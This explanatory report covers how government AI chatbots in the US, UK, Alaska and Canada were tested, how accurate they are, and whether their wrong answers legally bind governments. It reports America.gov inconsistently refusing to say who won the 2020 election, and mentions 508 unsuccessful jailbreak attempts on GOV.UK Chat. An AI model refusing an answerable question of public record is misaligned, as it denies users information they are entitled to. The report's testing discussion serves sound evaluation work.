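When America.gov opened on 29 September 2026, reporters were more interested in whether it would contradict the president than in passports and pensions. It runs on Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok, and Oberoi notes that it accepts typed and spoken questions and PDF files. On the first day it answered that Joe Biden had won the 2020 election and that federal assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the outcome. According to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), an outside group, the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, looked at its answers about elections and immigration and found that they were generally based on government records, even where those records contradicted the administration.

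By the next morning, some users were getting refusals. In *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6*, Lotz (2026) reports asking at about 9:15 who had won the 2020 election and being told that the service did not provide "political commentary, including election results". A colleague in Arkansas asked too and got the result. Lotz was getting answers again by the time the article appeared that afternoon. The chatbot also still rejected the president's claim that inflation under Biden had been the worst ever.

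Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, called this censorship. That may be right, but the evidence doesn't establish it. A former government technology official told Lotz that when a question is borderline political, a model may answer it one time and refuse it the next, purely by chance. Gemini and Grok may also handle the same question differently, and the site stores some answers for up to two hours. Another expert thought the hidden instructions might be steering answers towards what the president or his party wanted. The agency responsible did not immediately answer questions about the chatbot's restrictions, and the White House said only that it would continue to update the service.

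The winner of a presidential election is a matter of official record, so the chatbot was refusing a question it could have answered from its sources. It also treated people differently when they asked the same question on the same morning. If it did the same with a question about a filing deadline, one person would get the date and another would get nothing. Results from a launch-day test might also be out of date by the following afternoon.

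The health questions were closer to the service's purpose. Gounder, an infectious disease doctor, asked the chatbot 37 of them for CBS News, in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*. They covered autism, vaccines and other subjects, and the chatbot got some right and some wrong. Its answers cite agencies under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, whose views on vaccines are far from those of most doctors, so an answer could match its official source and still be medically wrong.

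America.gov is meant mainly to help people with benefits, forms, fees and deadlines, but these early tests give no accuracy figure for any of them. Such figures will matter more once people can file applications through the site.

### Independent and official results compared

Canada's tax agency is the only body discussed here with accuracy figures for both its chatbot and its human staff. The agency's own figures are much higher than the auditors' for both. The agency tested a newer chatbot than the auditors did and reviewed a different mix of calls, so the gap does not prove that it graded itself generously. Still, the gap is a reason to have outsiders set some of the questions.

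The table covers assistants run by a city, a tax agency and national governments. None belongs to a specialist regulator, such as a financial or data protection authority, so the results may not apply to one. The table also leaves out GOV.UK Chat and Alaska's probate assistant, which went through longer testing.

| Who tested | Service | What they tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent** | | | |
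| The Markup and THE CITY, March 2024 | MyCity, New York | Questions on employment, housing and consumer law | Wrong on tips, cash and housing vouchers; no overall rate |
| Wong, August 2025 | MyGOV, Malaysia | Questions on ministers and new government measures | Wrong on several ministers and on two start dates; no overall rate |
| Canada's Auditor General, 2025, quoted by Nardi | Charlie, scripted version | 6 questions | 2 accurate; other public AI tools, 5 accurate |
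| Office of the Auditor General of Canada, February–May 2025 | Human staff at Canada's tax agency | 167 calls with general questions | 17% accurate on individual taxes, 56% on benefits, 54% on business taxes |
| Gounder, September 2026 | America.gov | 37 health questions | Some right, some wrong |
| **Researchers working with the operator** | | | |
| Branco and colleagues, October 2025 | gov.pt assistant, Portugal | 292 questions, graded by an LLM judge | About 4 out of 5 for similarity to the expected answer |
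| **The operator itself** | | | |
| Canada's tax agency, quoted by Nardi | Charlie, scripted version | The agency's own testing | 70% accurate at one stage |
| Canada's tax agency, 2025, quoted by Nardi | Charlie, generative version | Testing before release | About 90% accurate |
| Canada Revenue Agency, 2025 | Human staff | Recorded calls, mostly about individual accounts | 92% accurate |
| Canada.ca Experience Office, December 2025–January 2026 | AI Answers, Canada | 1,155 answers to real questions | 96.7% accurate |

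## How were GOV.UK Chat and Alaska's probate assistant tested and launched?

GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions from guidance across central government, took almost three years to go from first prototype to official launch. The Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA), built for the state's court system, deals only with probate, the court process for passing on a dead person's property. Its builders planned to finish in three months but took well over a year. Both operators have described their testing in some detail, and they differed on how many wrong answers they could accept.

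### The first version of GOV.UK Chat

The Government Digital Service had a prototype of GOV.UK Chat in July 2023 and tested it in five phases, each lasting a couple of weeks. Staff carried out the first three phases, and colleagues from across government tried to make the chatbot give answers it shouldn't. A dozen users took part in the fourth phase, and the fifth was the pilot with 1,000 invited users.

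This version ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and treated each web page as a single block of text. Some pages were too long for the model, so the chatbot failed to answer some questions that GOV.UK covered. The Government Digital Service also saw a few hallucinations, mostly after ambiguous or inappropriate questions. It decided to make answers more accurate by improving the search and helping people ask clearer questions, and those two decisions led to much of the later design.

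### Two public pilots

In November 2024 the team put links to the chatbot on selected GOV.UK pages for businesses and let people in from a waiting list. By then it used GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model. The Government Digital Service reports that 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions in this pilot. Staff scored 1,084 of the answers by hand, about one in 22. During development, specialists at HM Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, had also scored answers, and the team had compared the chatbot's answers with examples written by content designers.

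The researchers gave 99 people five timed tasks each and asked another 15 to keep a week-long diary of their chatbot use. The Government Digital Service said the pilot showed that the chatbot was faster and easier than browsing GOV.UK, but only "comparable to" the site's ordinary search. That is a modest gain, because ordinary search sends people to the official text and cannot invent an answer. Users did find the chatbot a better place to start exploring a subject, because it could combine information from several pages.

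Some people in the web pilot got no answer because of how they had phrased their question, so the team let the chatbot ask for clarification. If someone typed "Can I still get the grant if I work?", for instance, it could ask which grant they meant.

The second pilot ran in the GOV.UK app for four weeks in October 2025 and used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 model. In that time, 641 people asked 2,670 questions. The team reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions within the chatbot's remit, a much larger share of the conversations than it reviewed in the web pilot.

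During the two pilots, users made 508 attempts to "jailbreak" GOV.UK Chat, or trick it into producing something inappropriate or harmful, and the Government Digital Service reports that none succeeded. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, had also tried to break the chatbot and found it resilient overall, but warned that nobody could guarantee that every future attempt would fail.

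### How the design changed

The chatbot now splits pages by their headings, so it can handle the long pages that the first version could not. The filter for personal data removes whole documents, so it probably removes some useful guidance too. When a department publishes or updates a page, GOV.UK's publishing system sends the new text to the chatbot's search index, so a correction should reach users without anyone rebuilding the database.

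According to the Government Digital Service, the chatbot also cannot access external sites such as the Office for National Statistics website, online services such as Universal Credit, or anything a person has entered in an application. It can explain the general rules for a benefit, but it cannot find out why someone's payment is late.

In question routing, a language model sorts incoming questions by type. It has no fixed decision tree to follow, so it has to infer what the person wants. If it misclassifies a question about the rules as a request for advice, the user may get no answer even though GOV.UK has one. The team checks for such errors by testing the routing on questions that staff have already labelled with the correct category.

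The team allows for partial answers and instructs the model to cite the GOV.UK content it uses. The Government Digital Service says that citing this content makes answers more reliable and prevents invented links.

One set of checks blocks inappropriate questions before the model writes anything, and a final check covers the answer's tone, quality and advice. A polite, well-written answer that leaves out one condition might pass both, so the chatbot still depends heavily on finding the right passages.

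The final check also adds to the wait, because the user sees nothing until the whole answer has passed. Answers took an average of 10.7 seconds in testing. The Government Digital Service found that users accepted this wait, although satisfaction rose when it simulated faster answers in a study with 144 people. It is considering showing the start of an answer while the model writes the rest, but would first have to redesign some of the checks.

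### Six criteria for a good answer

The team judged each new version by six criteria. A change had to improve at least one without making any other worse. The table shows how the criteria apply to the earlier answer about the invented carer's grant, "You can keep your carer's grant if you earn £150 a week or less after tax."

| Criterion | What the team wants | The carer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | The answer strictly follows the GOV.UK content that the search found. | Passes, because the passage gives the £150 limit |
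| Relevance and answer rate | The chatbot addresses the question and deals correctly with questions outside its remit. | Passes |
| Factual accuracy | Every fact agrees with GOV.UK. | Passes, even though the regulation differs slightly |
| Factual completeness | The answer includes all necessary details. | Fails, because it omits the duty to report a new job |
| Reliability | Performance and answers are consistent. | Unknown until someone asks the question repeatedly |
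| Reputational safety | The chatbot avoids inappropriate or inaccurate content. | Contains nothing inappropriate |

People cannot grade every answer each time the team adjusts the system, so the team also uses an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. The team has a private set of questions with ideal answers for this grading. The judge's measures include factual precision, which is normally the share of facts in the chatbot's answer that are correct, and factual recall, which is the share of facts in the ideal answer that the chatbot included.

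Suppose the ideal answer to the carer contains two facts, the £150 limit and the 14 days for reporting a job. The chatbot gave only one of them. That fact was correct, so the answer's precision was 100%, but its recall was 50% because the other fact was missing. A team that measured only precision would have given this answer a perfect score.

### What "90% accurate" means

The Government Digital Service reports that GOV.UK Chat's accuracy rose from 76% in its earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics. Subject experts and automated tools both helped score the answers. Assessors counted an answer as accurate only if it met "all the standards of published content". Many of the answers that failed addressed only part of the question, so an answer could fail without containing a false statement.

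That is a sensible standard, because the carer who never hears about the 14 days loses money just like one who is told the wrong limit. But the 10% of answers that failed must include both false statements and omissions, and the Government Digital Service doesn't give the proportion of each. It also doesn't explain how assessors scored partial answers that included a statement of their limits.

The definition also makes Britain's 90% hard to compare with the 96.7% for Canada's AI Answers, whose evaluators counted fully correct and useful answers separately.

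The rise from 76% does not come from a controlled comparison either, because the chatbot changed models more than once and its pilots moved from business questions to government services in general. The chatbot may also have declined a different share of questions at the start, and declining hard questions can raise accuracy. The Government Digital Service credits the rise to both its data scientists and improvements in the models, which seems fair.

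In the latest results, the chatbot answered 88% of questions within its remit. If the 90% applies to the questions it answered, then out of every 100 questions within its remit, it answers about 79 accurately, gives an inaccurate or incomplete answer to 9, and leaves 12 unanswered. Its selective error rate, which counts only the questions it answered, would then be 10%.

Satisfaction surveys showed little of the improvement. Just under 65% of respondents were satisfied with the chatbot in 2023, compared with 64% in the app pilot. This comparison is rough because the second survey was very small. But users often cannot tell whether an answer about tax or benefits is right, so they may be satisfied with a wrong one.

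The Government Digital Service also reports that its chatbot scores higher than widely used consumer AI assistants on questions about government, but it doesn't name those assistants or give their scores. If assessors used the same standard for all of them, the Service's chatbot had an advantage because it writes only from GOV.UK.

### GOV.UK Chat's release

GOV.UK Chat became available as an optional feature of the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026 and officially launched on 14 May. The app had 563,000 registered users that month, about 7,800 of whom had tried the chatbot before the official launch, according to Trendall (2026) in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*.

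The Government Digital Service reported "the same level of performance" as in the recent pilot but gave no new accuracy figure. If performance was the same, and if all of the first 15,000 questions were within the chatbot's remit, about 1,300 received an inaccurate or incomplete answer in seven weeks. The true number is probably lower, because some questions must have fallen outside the remit. The most common questions were about tax, driving and transport, and benefits, where mistakes can cost people money.

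Shortly before the release, a member of the House of Lords asked how the government had assessed the chatbot's accuracy. The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replied that the government relied on user testing and "independent evaluation", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). She didn't name the evaluator or give a result. The AI Security Institute's work concerned safety and misuse, not whether answers on subjects such as tax were right. Tax specialists have since tested the chatbot on tax questions.

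*About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the official description of the chatbot, still called it "experimental" when it was updated six days before the release. It also advises people to clear their earlier messages before asking about something new, to get more accurate answers. The chatbot uses previous messages to interpret each question, so details from an earlier subject can affect the next answer.

### Legal information and legal advice

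AVA's builders had to respect the rule that everyone who works for Alaska's courts may give the public legal information but not legal advice. The Alaska Court System's guide for employees, *Making the Distinction Between Legal Information and Legal Advice* (2014), explains that legal information is generally about the court's procedures, rules, records and forms. Legal advice is usually an opinion tailored to help someone decide whether to take an action or which option to choose.

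Court clerks may not give legal advice, mainly because a court has to be neutral. A landlord and the tenant he wants to evict may both ask the same clerk for help, and the clerk must not favour either. State law also allows only licensed lawyers to give legal advice, but even a clerk who is a lawyer may not give it at work, because doing so would compromise the court's neutrality. By the same reasoning, a chatbot with perfect knowledge of probate law could not give legal advice either.

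The guide includes many examples, some of which are shortened here:

| Question | What staff may do |
|---|---|
| My tenant hasn't paid rent for two months. How do I get him out? | Name the type of case to file and provide the forms and instructions. |
| Only one tenant signed the lease. Should I sue everyone who lived there? | Decline, and suggest asking a lawyer about this one point. |
| How can I collect the money the court awarded me? | Explain the options, such as taking it from the debtor's wages or bank account. |
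| What do you think I should do about this ticket? | Explain what happens if the person contests it and what happens if they don't. |
| Has the time limit for my claim run out? | Decline, and suggest a lawyer or legal research. |

According to the guide for staff, "How do I" usually introduces a request for information and "Should I" a request for advice, but these phrases are only clues. The person with the ticket asked what to do, and the clerk could still explain the choices. A chatbot that refused every question containing "should" would turn away people a clerk would help.

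The time limit is a harder case. Staff are not allowed to state the general time limit, even if they know it, because the person may have left out a fact that changes it. A correct statement of the rule could then lead someone to give up a valid claim or wait too long. A chatbot has the same problem because its only information about the user's case is what the user has typed.

Court staff who explain someone's options must include all the appropriate ones, because omitting one could influence the person's choice. An incomplete answer from a court is therefore less useful and can also compromise the court's neutrality.

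The guide also warns staff not to use the rule as an excuse for not helping. They should ask questions to find out what the person needs, explain why they can't give advice, and refer the person to someone who can. The Alaska Court System's *About Representing Yourself* gives the public a similar list of what staff may and may not do. *Safe Harbor National Scan* surveys policies on the same distinction in courts elsewhere in the United States.

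AVA follows the same division. According to the Alaska Court System's list of frequently asked questions, *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)*, it can explain probate procedures and identify useful forms. It cannot tell users what to do, predict what will happen in their case, or review a will or a completed form. GOV.UK Chat also avoids giving advice, but the British government does not usually decide disputes between the chatbot's users. Relatives disputing an estate could both consult AVA, and the same court might then decide their case.

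### Three months that became more than a year

The court already had a helpline where its employees give free guidance on family law, and it hoped AVA could do something similar for probate at low cost. The National Center for State Courts, which supports courts across the country, provided an initial grant and advice. Tom Martin, a lawyer who founded the legal technology company LawDroid, built the system.

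In February 2025, *Chatbots for justice* (Runyon, 2025) reported that AVA was in its final testing phase. The team was still comparing models from OpenAI and Anthropic for accuracy and tone. Much of the work involved converting the court's web pages into documents AVA could use and preventing it from drawing on anything else. The chatbot became available to the public eleven months later.

When testers asked AVA where to get legal help, it suggested the alumni network of a law school in Alaska, but Alaska has no law school. Someone from another state might have believed the answer. AVA was supposed to use only the court's documents. Aubrie Souza, a consultant at the National Center for State Courts, described the mistake in NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026), and said the team had trouble with hallucinations whichever model it used.

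Early versions also kept offering condolences, and test users complained that they were tired of hearing how sorry everyone was for their loss, so the team removed most of the sympathy. Martin wanted a model that would follow rules and give explanations in plain language, and he found that some models were much better at following rules than others.

### From 91 questions to 16

The team wrote 91 questions that people might ask about probate, such as which form to use to transfer a dead relative's car into their own name. Team members asked AVA each question, recorded the reply, and judged how accurate and clear it was. LawDroid then adjusted the system, and the team tested it again.

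A person had to review every reply, and the full set of questions proved too time-consuming to repeat. Jeannie Sato, who runs the court's access to justice services, told NBC News that the team had cut the list to 16 questions. AVA had previously got some of them wrong, some were complicated, and others were basic questions that people would probably ask often. Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers, puts the shorter list at 15. Its notes link to both lists but give no score for AVA's answers.

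The shorter list is useful for checking whether an old mistake has come back after a change. It cannot give a reliable error rate, because it contains few questions and the team chose some of them because AVA had failed them. LawDroid had also been adjusting AVA in response to these questions, so good results on them might not carry over to new ones.

Staff time was a much larger constraint than computing. Martin told NBC News that with one configuration, 20 questions cost about 11 cents to answer. Runyon advises planning for at least 30% of one employee's time to maintain the documents and review answers, and 30% of another's for technical work. A small court may find this staff time harder to provide than the money for the model.

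### The lowered aim and the launch

Stacey Marz, the court system's administrative director, wanted a higher standard for AVA than for other new technology, which she is normally happy to release in a basic version and improve later. She told NBC News that "we need to be 100% accurate" because wrong or incomplete information could seriously harm a person, a family or an estate.

The team didn't achieve that, and Marz changed the goal. The court had wanted AVA to listen to someone's situation and explain what they need, as its human facilitators do. Marz was no longer confident that a chatbot could do this, because of the remaining "inaccuracies and some incompleteness", though she thought better models might eventually do it.

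AVA opened to the public in January 2026. According to one report, the Alaska Court System launched it in November 2025 and had paused it by 3 January, but on 3 January NBC News was still reporting a launch planned for late January. The court's page, *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)*, still offered the chatbot on 21 May 2026, with no notice of a pause.

Users must accept terms before they begin using AVA. Each answer comes with links to the court pages AVA relied on, and the Alaska Court System tells people to check the answer against them. The court keeps transcripts and may ask outside organisations to audit the answers and publish a report. No such report seems to have appeared. Having probate specialists grade a random sample of the transcripts would show how AVA performs on questions its builders did not write.

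### How the two launches compare

| | GOV.UK Chat | AVA |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Guidance across central government, about 100,000 pages | Probate in Alaska, from the court's own web pages |
| Who judged the answers | The operator's staff, specialists from departments and an LLM judge | The project team |
| Size of the tests | 1,084 answers scored in the web pilot and 1,338 reviewed in the app pilot | 91 questions, later cut to 15 or 16 |
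| Accuracy at launch | 90%, with an answer rate of 88% | No published figure |
| Standard the operator set | Release at 90% and keep improving | 100% accuracy, then a narrower role |
| Results since launch | Same performance as in the pilot, according to the operator | None published |

The GOV.UK Chat team tested far more answers than the Alaska team because it had data scientists, departmental experts and automated grading. AVA should have been much easier to test because its subject is narrow. A probate specialist can learn every page it uses, while nobody could know all 100,000 pages behind GOV.UK Chat. The Alaska team had people read each reply, which probably made its individual judgments more dependable but limited how many it could make.

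Neither operator has published an accuracy figure from an independent evaluator. A system's builders tend to think of the questions they designed it to answer, and outsiders might think of others. The British team partly avoided this problem because thousands of members of the public wrote the questions in its pilots, but its own side still decided which answers were good enough.

Britain's Government Digital Service is easier to hold to account for errors because it published the accuracy rate at which it was prepared to launch. It had acknowledged in 2024 that no one in the industry had reached 100% accuracy. People can dispute the rate it chose, since one inaccurate or incomplete answer in ten is a lot for someone asking about a benefit. An average across all topics could also hide a subject on which the chatbot does much worse.

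Marz was right that mistakes about an estate can do serious harm, but users can't tell from a goal of 100% accuracy how often AVA is wrong. Limiting what the chatbot attempts may have reduced the harm it can do, though without a published score nobody outside the project knows by how much. High accuracy may be possible on a limited range of legal questions. Runyon reports 99% accuracy for Beagle+, a legal chatbot from the People's Law School in British Columbia, without explaining how its testers counted errors.

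The lack of a score will also make AVA harder to maintain. Martin expects the court will need to check AVA regularly as AI companies retire old models and release new ones. When the British team changes models, it can rerun its test questions to see whether accuracy has fallen below 90%. The Alaska team can repeat its 15 or 16 questions, but AVA could get all of them right and still have become worse at answering other probate questions.

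## Is the government bound by a wrong answer from its chatbot?

A wrong answer from a government chatbot usually does not bind the government, at least in the United States. When a federal agency gives someone a wrong answer, courts will almost never order it to pay that person money that a statute denies them. British and Swiss law give more weight to a person's reliance on an official statement, but they set conditions that a chatbot's answer may not meet. Most of this law comes from disputes over human officials and printed forms, so applying it to chatbots involves some guesswork. The chatbot rulings discussed below, from Canada and Germany, concern private companies.

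### Why estoppel rarely works against the US government

Estoppel is a legal rule that can stop a party from going back on a statement another person relied on. The leading modern case on using it against the federal government is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947). In March 1945, farmers in Idaho applied to a government-owned corporation to insure 460 acres of spring wheat. They told the local committee acting for the corporation that they were reseeding 400 of those acres, which had been sown with winter wheat. The committee told them the whole crop was insurable. Drought destroyed most of it in July, and the corporation refused to pay for the reseeded land because a regulation excluded it.

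The Court accepted that the farmers had reasonably believed they were insured, and it assumed that a private insurer would have had to pay. The government did not have to, because anyone who deals with it takes the risk that its agent is exceeding his authority, even if the agent doesn't know the limits himself. The regulation had appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, which by law counted as notice to everyone. Justice Jackson, dissenting, thought it absurd to expect farmers to know what was in the Register, because reading it regularly would leave them no time to plant crops.

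On this reasoning, people who use an official chatbot are presumed to know the regulation behind its answer. Few of them could understand the regulation, which is largely why governments offer chatbots.

The U.S. Supreme Court applied the same approach in *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981), which involved a conversation much like one with a chatbot. In June 1974 a woman spent about 15 minutes with a Social Security official and asked whether she qualified for a benefit for widowed mothers. He wrongly said no, and she left without filing the written application that the law required. His staff manual told him to recommend filing whenever an applicant was unsure. She learned the truth in May 1975, applied, and received the maximum 12 months of back payments. She also wanted payments for the year before her first visit, which she would have been able to get if she had applied that day.

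The Court ruled against her, holding that the manual had no legal force and that the official's mistake fell well short of the "affirmative misconduct" that might justify estoppel in another case. It did not define "affirmative misconduct", and Justice Marshall complained in his dissent that the message to lower courts was "we will know an estoppel when we see one".

Lower courts kept looking for a suitable case, and one thought it had found one in the case of Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder with a disability pension for poor eyesight. He drove a school bus part-time and could keep his pension as long as he earned less than 80% of the current pay for his old job. In 1986 he was offered overtime and asked a Navy personnel specialist how much he could earn. The specialist told him he would lose the pension only if he went over the limit two years running, and gave him an official form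 saying the same. But Congress had changed the period to one year in 1982. Richmond earned $19,936, which put him over the limit, and he lost six months of payments, worth $3,993.

A RAG system that retrieves an outdated page makes the same mistake as that specialist. The appeals court treated providing the old form as affirmative misconduct and ordered payment, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the order in *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990). The Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only if Congress has appropriated it, and Congress had appropriated money only for pensions that met the statutory conditions. The Court noted that it had never upheld an estoppel claim for public money and had reversed every finding of estoppel against the government that it had reviewed. It left open whether estoppel could succeed in a case that did not involve Treasury money.

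Justice Stevens agreed that Richmond should lose but called the constitutional argument "a red herring". He pointed out that Congress appropriates money for a whole pension programme, and a payment made because of a mistaken reading of the rules still comes out of that appropriation. He doubted that the Court would apply its rule to a totally disabled serviceman who permanently lost his pension after relying on an official promise. The Court did not adopt his view, so a claim for a benefit that the statute rules out will fail, however misleading the chatbot's answer was.

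Richmond had also asked the wrong office. The board that first heard his case said the pension agency itself would presumably have given him the current rule. People who use a chatbot for the whole government, such as America.gov, are in a similar position, because the office that answers them usually doesn't decide their claim. In Heckler v. Community Health Services (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed the government to recover funds from a health provider that had followed wrong advice from Travelers, a company acting as the government's agent. A company that builds or runs an agency's chatbot probably has no more power to bind the agency than Travelers did.

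### Getting the benefit, the tax or the penalty back

People who followed a wrong answer may want a benefit they missed or want to avoid a tax bill, or they may accept the bill but object to a penalty on top of it. US law treats these requests differently.

A benefit is hard to recover unless Congress has provided for the mistake. In 1989, Congress did so for people in Hansen's position. Under the Social Security Administration's *Deemed Filing Date Based on Misinformation*, someone who did not apply because the agency misinformed them can have their application treated as filed on the day they received the wrong advice, or on the day they became eligible if that was later. In one of the agency's examples, an employee tells a 60-year-old widow that she must wait until she is 62. When she learns the truth two years later, she can claim the earlier filing date.

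This rule may not cover a chatbot's wrong answer, because the information must have come from "one of our employees" acting in an official capacity, and a chatbot is not an employee. The Social Security Administration's staff manual, *Misinformation* (2023), also excludes general information on the agency's website, on the grounds that such material covers the basics of a programme and leaves out exceptions. A chatbot's answer appears on a website too, but it responds to a specific question, as the rule requires. A claimant could argue that the answer falls within the rule's purpose, but the word "employees" is a serious obstacle. The rule also excludes information from other government agencies, so an answer about Social Security from America.gov might fail on that ground too.

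The rule also requires proof beyond the claimant's word, and the agency prefers written evidence such as a letter or its own record of a call. A chatbot user could be better off than Hansen on this point if someone has kept the transcript.

Tax cases are simpler. Like the employee who wrongly expected to deduct her MBA, a taxpayer who follows a wrong answer still owes the tax, plus interest, if the IRS finds the error. Cauble points out that even a taxpayer who escapes a penalty may end up worse off than if they had never asked, because they may have made a decision they can't easily undo.

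Relief from penalties is easier to get. Cauble treats reliance on informal IRS guidance as one fact that may help a taxpayer show "reasonable cause" and "good faith". The IRS staff manual allows relief for taxpayers who relied on wrong oral advice from the agency. Staff consider whether the taxpayer took ordinary care in relying on the advice, whether the IRS had supplied the correct information elsewhere, and what records the taxpayer has. In 2021 the agency announced that reliance on its published FAQs can also establish reasonable cause. Relief also depends on the taxpayer's background. When a lawyer told the Tax Court that he had relied on the instructions for a tax form, the court replied that his education should have led him to get professional advice.

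*The Brave New World of Automated Agency Guidance*, a review by the tax law professor Zelenak, describes the law as harsher, saying that informal IRS guidance does not protect taxpayers even from penalties. The accounts may differ because they refer to different defences. The "reasonable basis" defence requires reliance on formal sources such as the tax code, regulations or court decisions, which excludes a chatbot's answer. The "reasonable cause" defence depends on all the facts, so an answer from an official chatbot could count, but taxpayers cannot be sure in advance that it will.

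### Legitimate expectation in the United Kingdom

Under the public-law doctrine of legitimate expectation, British courts can hold an authority to an assurance it gave. The usual test comes from a 1990 tax case, R v Inland Revenue Commissioners, ex parte MFK Underwriting Agents, in which the court said the assurance must be "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification". To hold the tax authority to an individual ruling, a taxpayer must also have disclosed all the relevant facts and made it plain that they wanted a considered answer and intended to rely on it.

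Even when someone meets the test, the court may let the authority go back on its word if the public interest is strong enough. In Coughlan (1999), a health authority had promised a severely disabled woman a home for life in a particular building and then decided to close it. The Court of Appeal held the authority to its promise because breaking it would have been so unfair as to be an abuse of power. It mattered that the promise was specific and made to a handful of people, whereas a chatbot may give the same answer to thousands. British courts are also very reluctant to enforce an expectation that would require an authority to do something a statute forbids.

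HM Revenue and Customs accepts in a published statement that it will usually be bound by clear and explicit information if the taxpayer reasonably relied on it, disclosed the relevant facts where necessary, and would lose money if the department applied the law strictly. It says there are exceptions because its first duty is to collect the tax that the law requires. This is still much more generous than the American position, because the taxpayer can sometimes avoid the tax as well as the penalty.

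An answer from GOV.UK Chat may not meet this test. The answer the carer got about the £150 limit was clear enough, but a court could easily regard the disclaimers in the app's terms as a relevant qualification. The department that pays a benefit or collects a tax could also object that it gave no assurance itself, because the chatbot comes from the Government Digital Service. A user might reply that the answer repeated the department's own guidance, but then she would do better to rely on the guidance, which carries fewer warnings. If the chatbot got the guidance wrong, she has only the chatbot's answer, and her case is much weaker.

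### Obvious and plausible errors in Switzerland

The Swiss Federal Chancellery addresses this question in its *FAQ* for federal offices, where an office planning a chatbot asks about using a disclaimer to warn people that the answers are unreliable. The reply starts from Article 9 of the Swiss constitution, which protects people against harm from state bodies that breach good faith.

According to the Chancellery, clearly wrong information from a chatbot should in principle have no legal consequences. But if someone acts on a wrong statement that seems plausible, such as an incorrect deadline, the authority must take the error into account so that the person does not suffer for it.

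This is a sensible way to divide the risk. Users don't need protection from an obviously absurd answer, such as a 400-year deadline for an appeal. A generative chatbot's more typical error is a plausible date in a well-written sentence, which users cannot recognise as wrong, and the Chancellery leaves the consequences of that error with the authority. In American law the same error could hardly be grounds for estoppel, because an innocent mistake is not affirmative misconduct.

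The guidance is less clear about disclaimers. The Chancellery wants the warning to be as visible as possible, so that users know to use another channel if they need reliable information. But the better the warning works, the easier it is to argue that a user should not have relied on the answer. The Chancellery asks whether a disclaimer is enough to satisfy Article 9 but doesn't answer the question. Its reply is also advice to officials, which a court doesn't have to follow.

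### A missed deadline in three countries

Suppose all three countries paid the carer's grant. The carer receives a letter demanding repayment and asks the agency's chatbot for the last day she can appeal. It gives her a date ten days too late. She appeals the day before that date, nine days after the real deadline.

In the United States, the carer's chances depend on who set the deadline. If the agency used the same rules as Social Security, she could ask it to accept a late request for "good cause". The Social Security Administration's *Good cause for missing the deadline to request review* lists the points that staff consider, including "Whether our action misled you". The parallel rule for Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for elderly and disabled people with little money, includes cases in which "we gave you incorrect or incomplete information" about when and how to ask for a review.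 Neither phrase mentions employees, so both fit a chatbot's answer better than the misinformation rule does. With a copy of the conversation, she would have a good argument.

She could be in much more trouble if she missed a deadline for going to court. In Bowles v. Russell (2007), a federal judge gave Bowles, a prisoner, 17 days to file an appeal when the law allowed 14. He filed two days after the legal deadline and a day before the judge's, and the U.S. Supreme Court held, 5 to 4, that the appeals court had no power to hear him. His lawyer admitted that he had not checked the judge's date, according to the ABA Journal's *Deadline-Error Case Overrules Precedent*. Dorf (2007), in *The Supreme Court's Most Kafkaesque Decision*, notes that Bowles lost his one chance of having a federal appeals court review his murder conviction.

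If an order signed by a judge could not save a late appeal, a wrong answer from that court's chatbot would not save one either. But the rule does not cover every deadline. In Boechler v. Commissioner (2022), the Supreme Court held that courts can extend the 30-day limit for asking the Tax Court to review certain tax collection decisions. The carer would need to find out which kind of deadline she had missed, which is difficult even for lawyers.

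In Britain, she probably would not need to argue legitimate expectation. People normally have one month to appeal to a tribunal about a benefit decision, and the tribunal can accept appeals up to 12 months after that. She would explain that she had relied on a date from an official service. The tribunal would not have to accept her late appeal, but it probably would, because she was only nine days late and had a good reason.

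The Swiss Chancellery's guidance, citing a legal commentary, describes a case close to hers, in which an appellant files late because the authority gave inaccurate instructions on how to appeal. The authority must accept the appeal if the appellant relied on the instructions and neither noticed the error nor should have noticed it with the care the circumstances called for. The carer can argue that a wrong date from a chatbot should be treated the same way.

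The weak point in her case is the letter. Swiss federal authorities must state the appeal deadline in their decisions, and agencies in the other two countries commonly do so too. If the correct date was on the second page, an official may ask why she trusted the chatbot over a document addressed to her. She might answer that she asked the chatbot because she found the letter hard to understand. That is believable, but she would have a stronger case in all three countries if the letter left out the deadline or gave only a period from which she had to calculate it, because the chatbot's date would then be the only one she had.

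Her late appeal is still more likely to succeed than a claim to keep money that the law denies her would be. Accepting the appeal gives her a hearing and costs the Treasury nothing unless she is right.

### Companies and their chatbots

The Supreme Court assumed in 1947 that a private insurer would have had to honour its agent's mistake. Companies have had little success arguing that a chatbot is different from a human agent.

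In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It replied that customers could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to a page where the airline stated that it did not give the reduction after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to think one part of the site was more accurate than another. The airline had to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest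 and fees.

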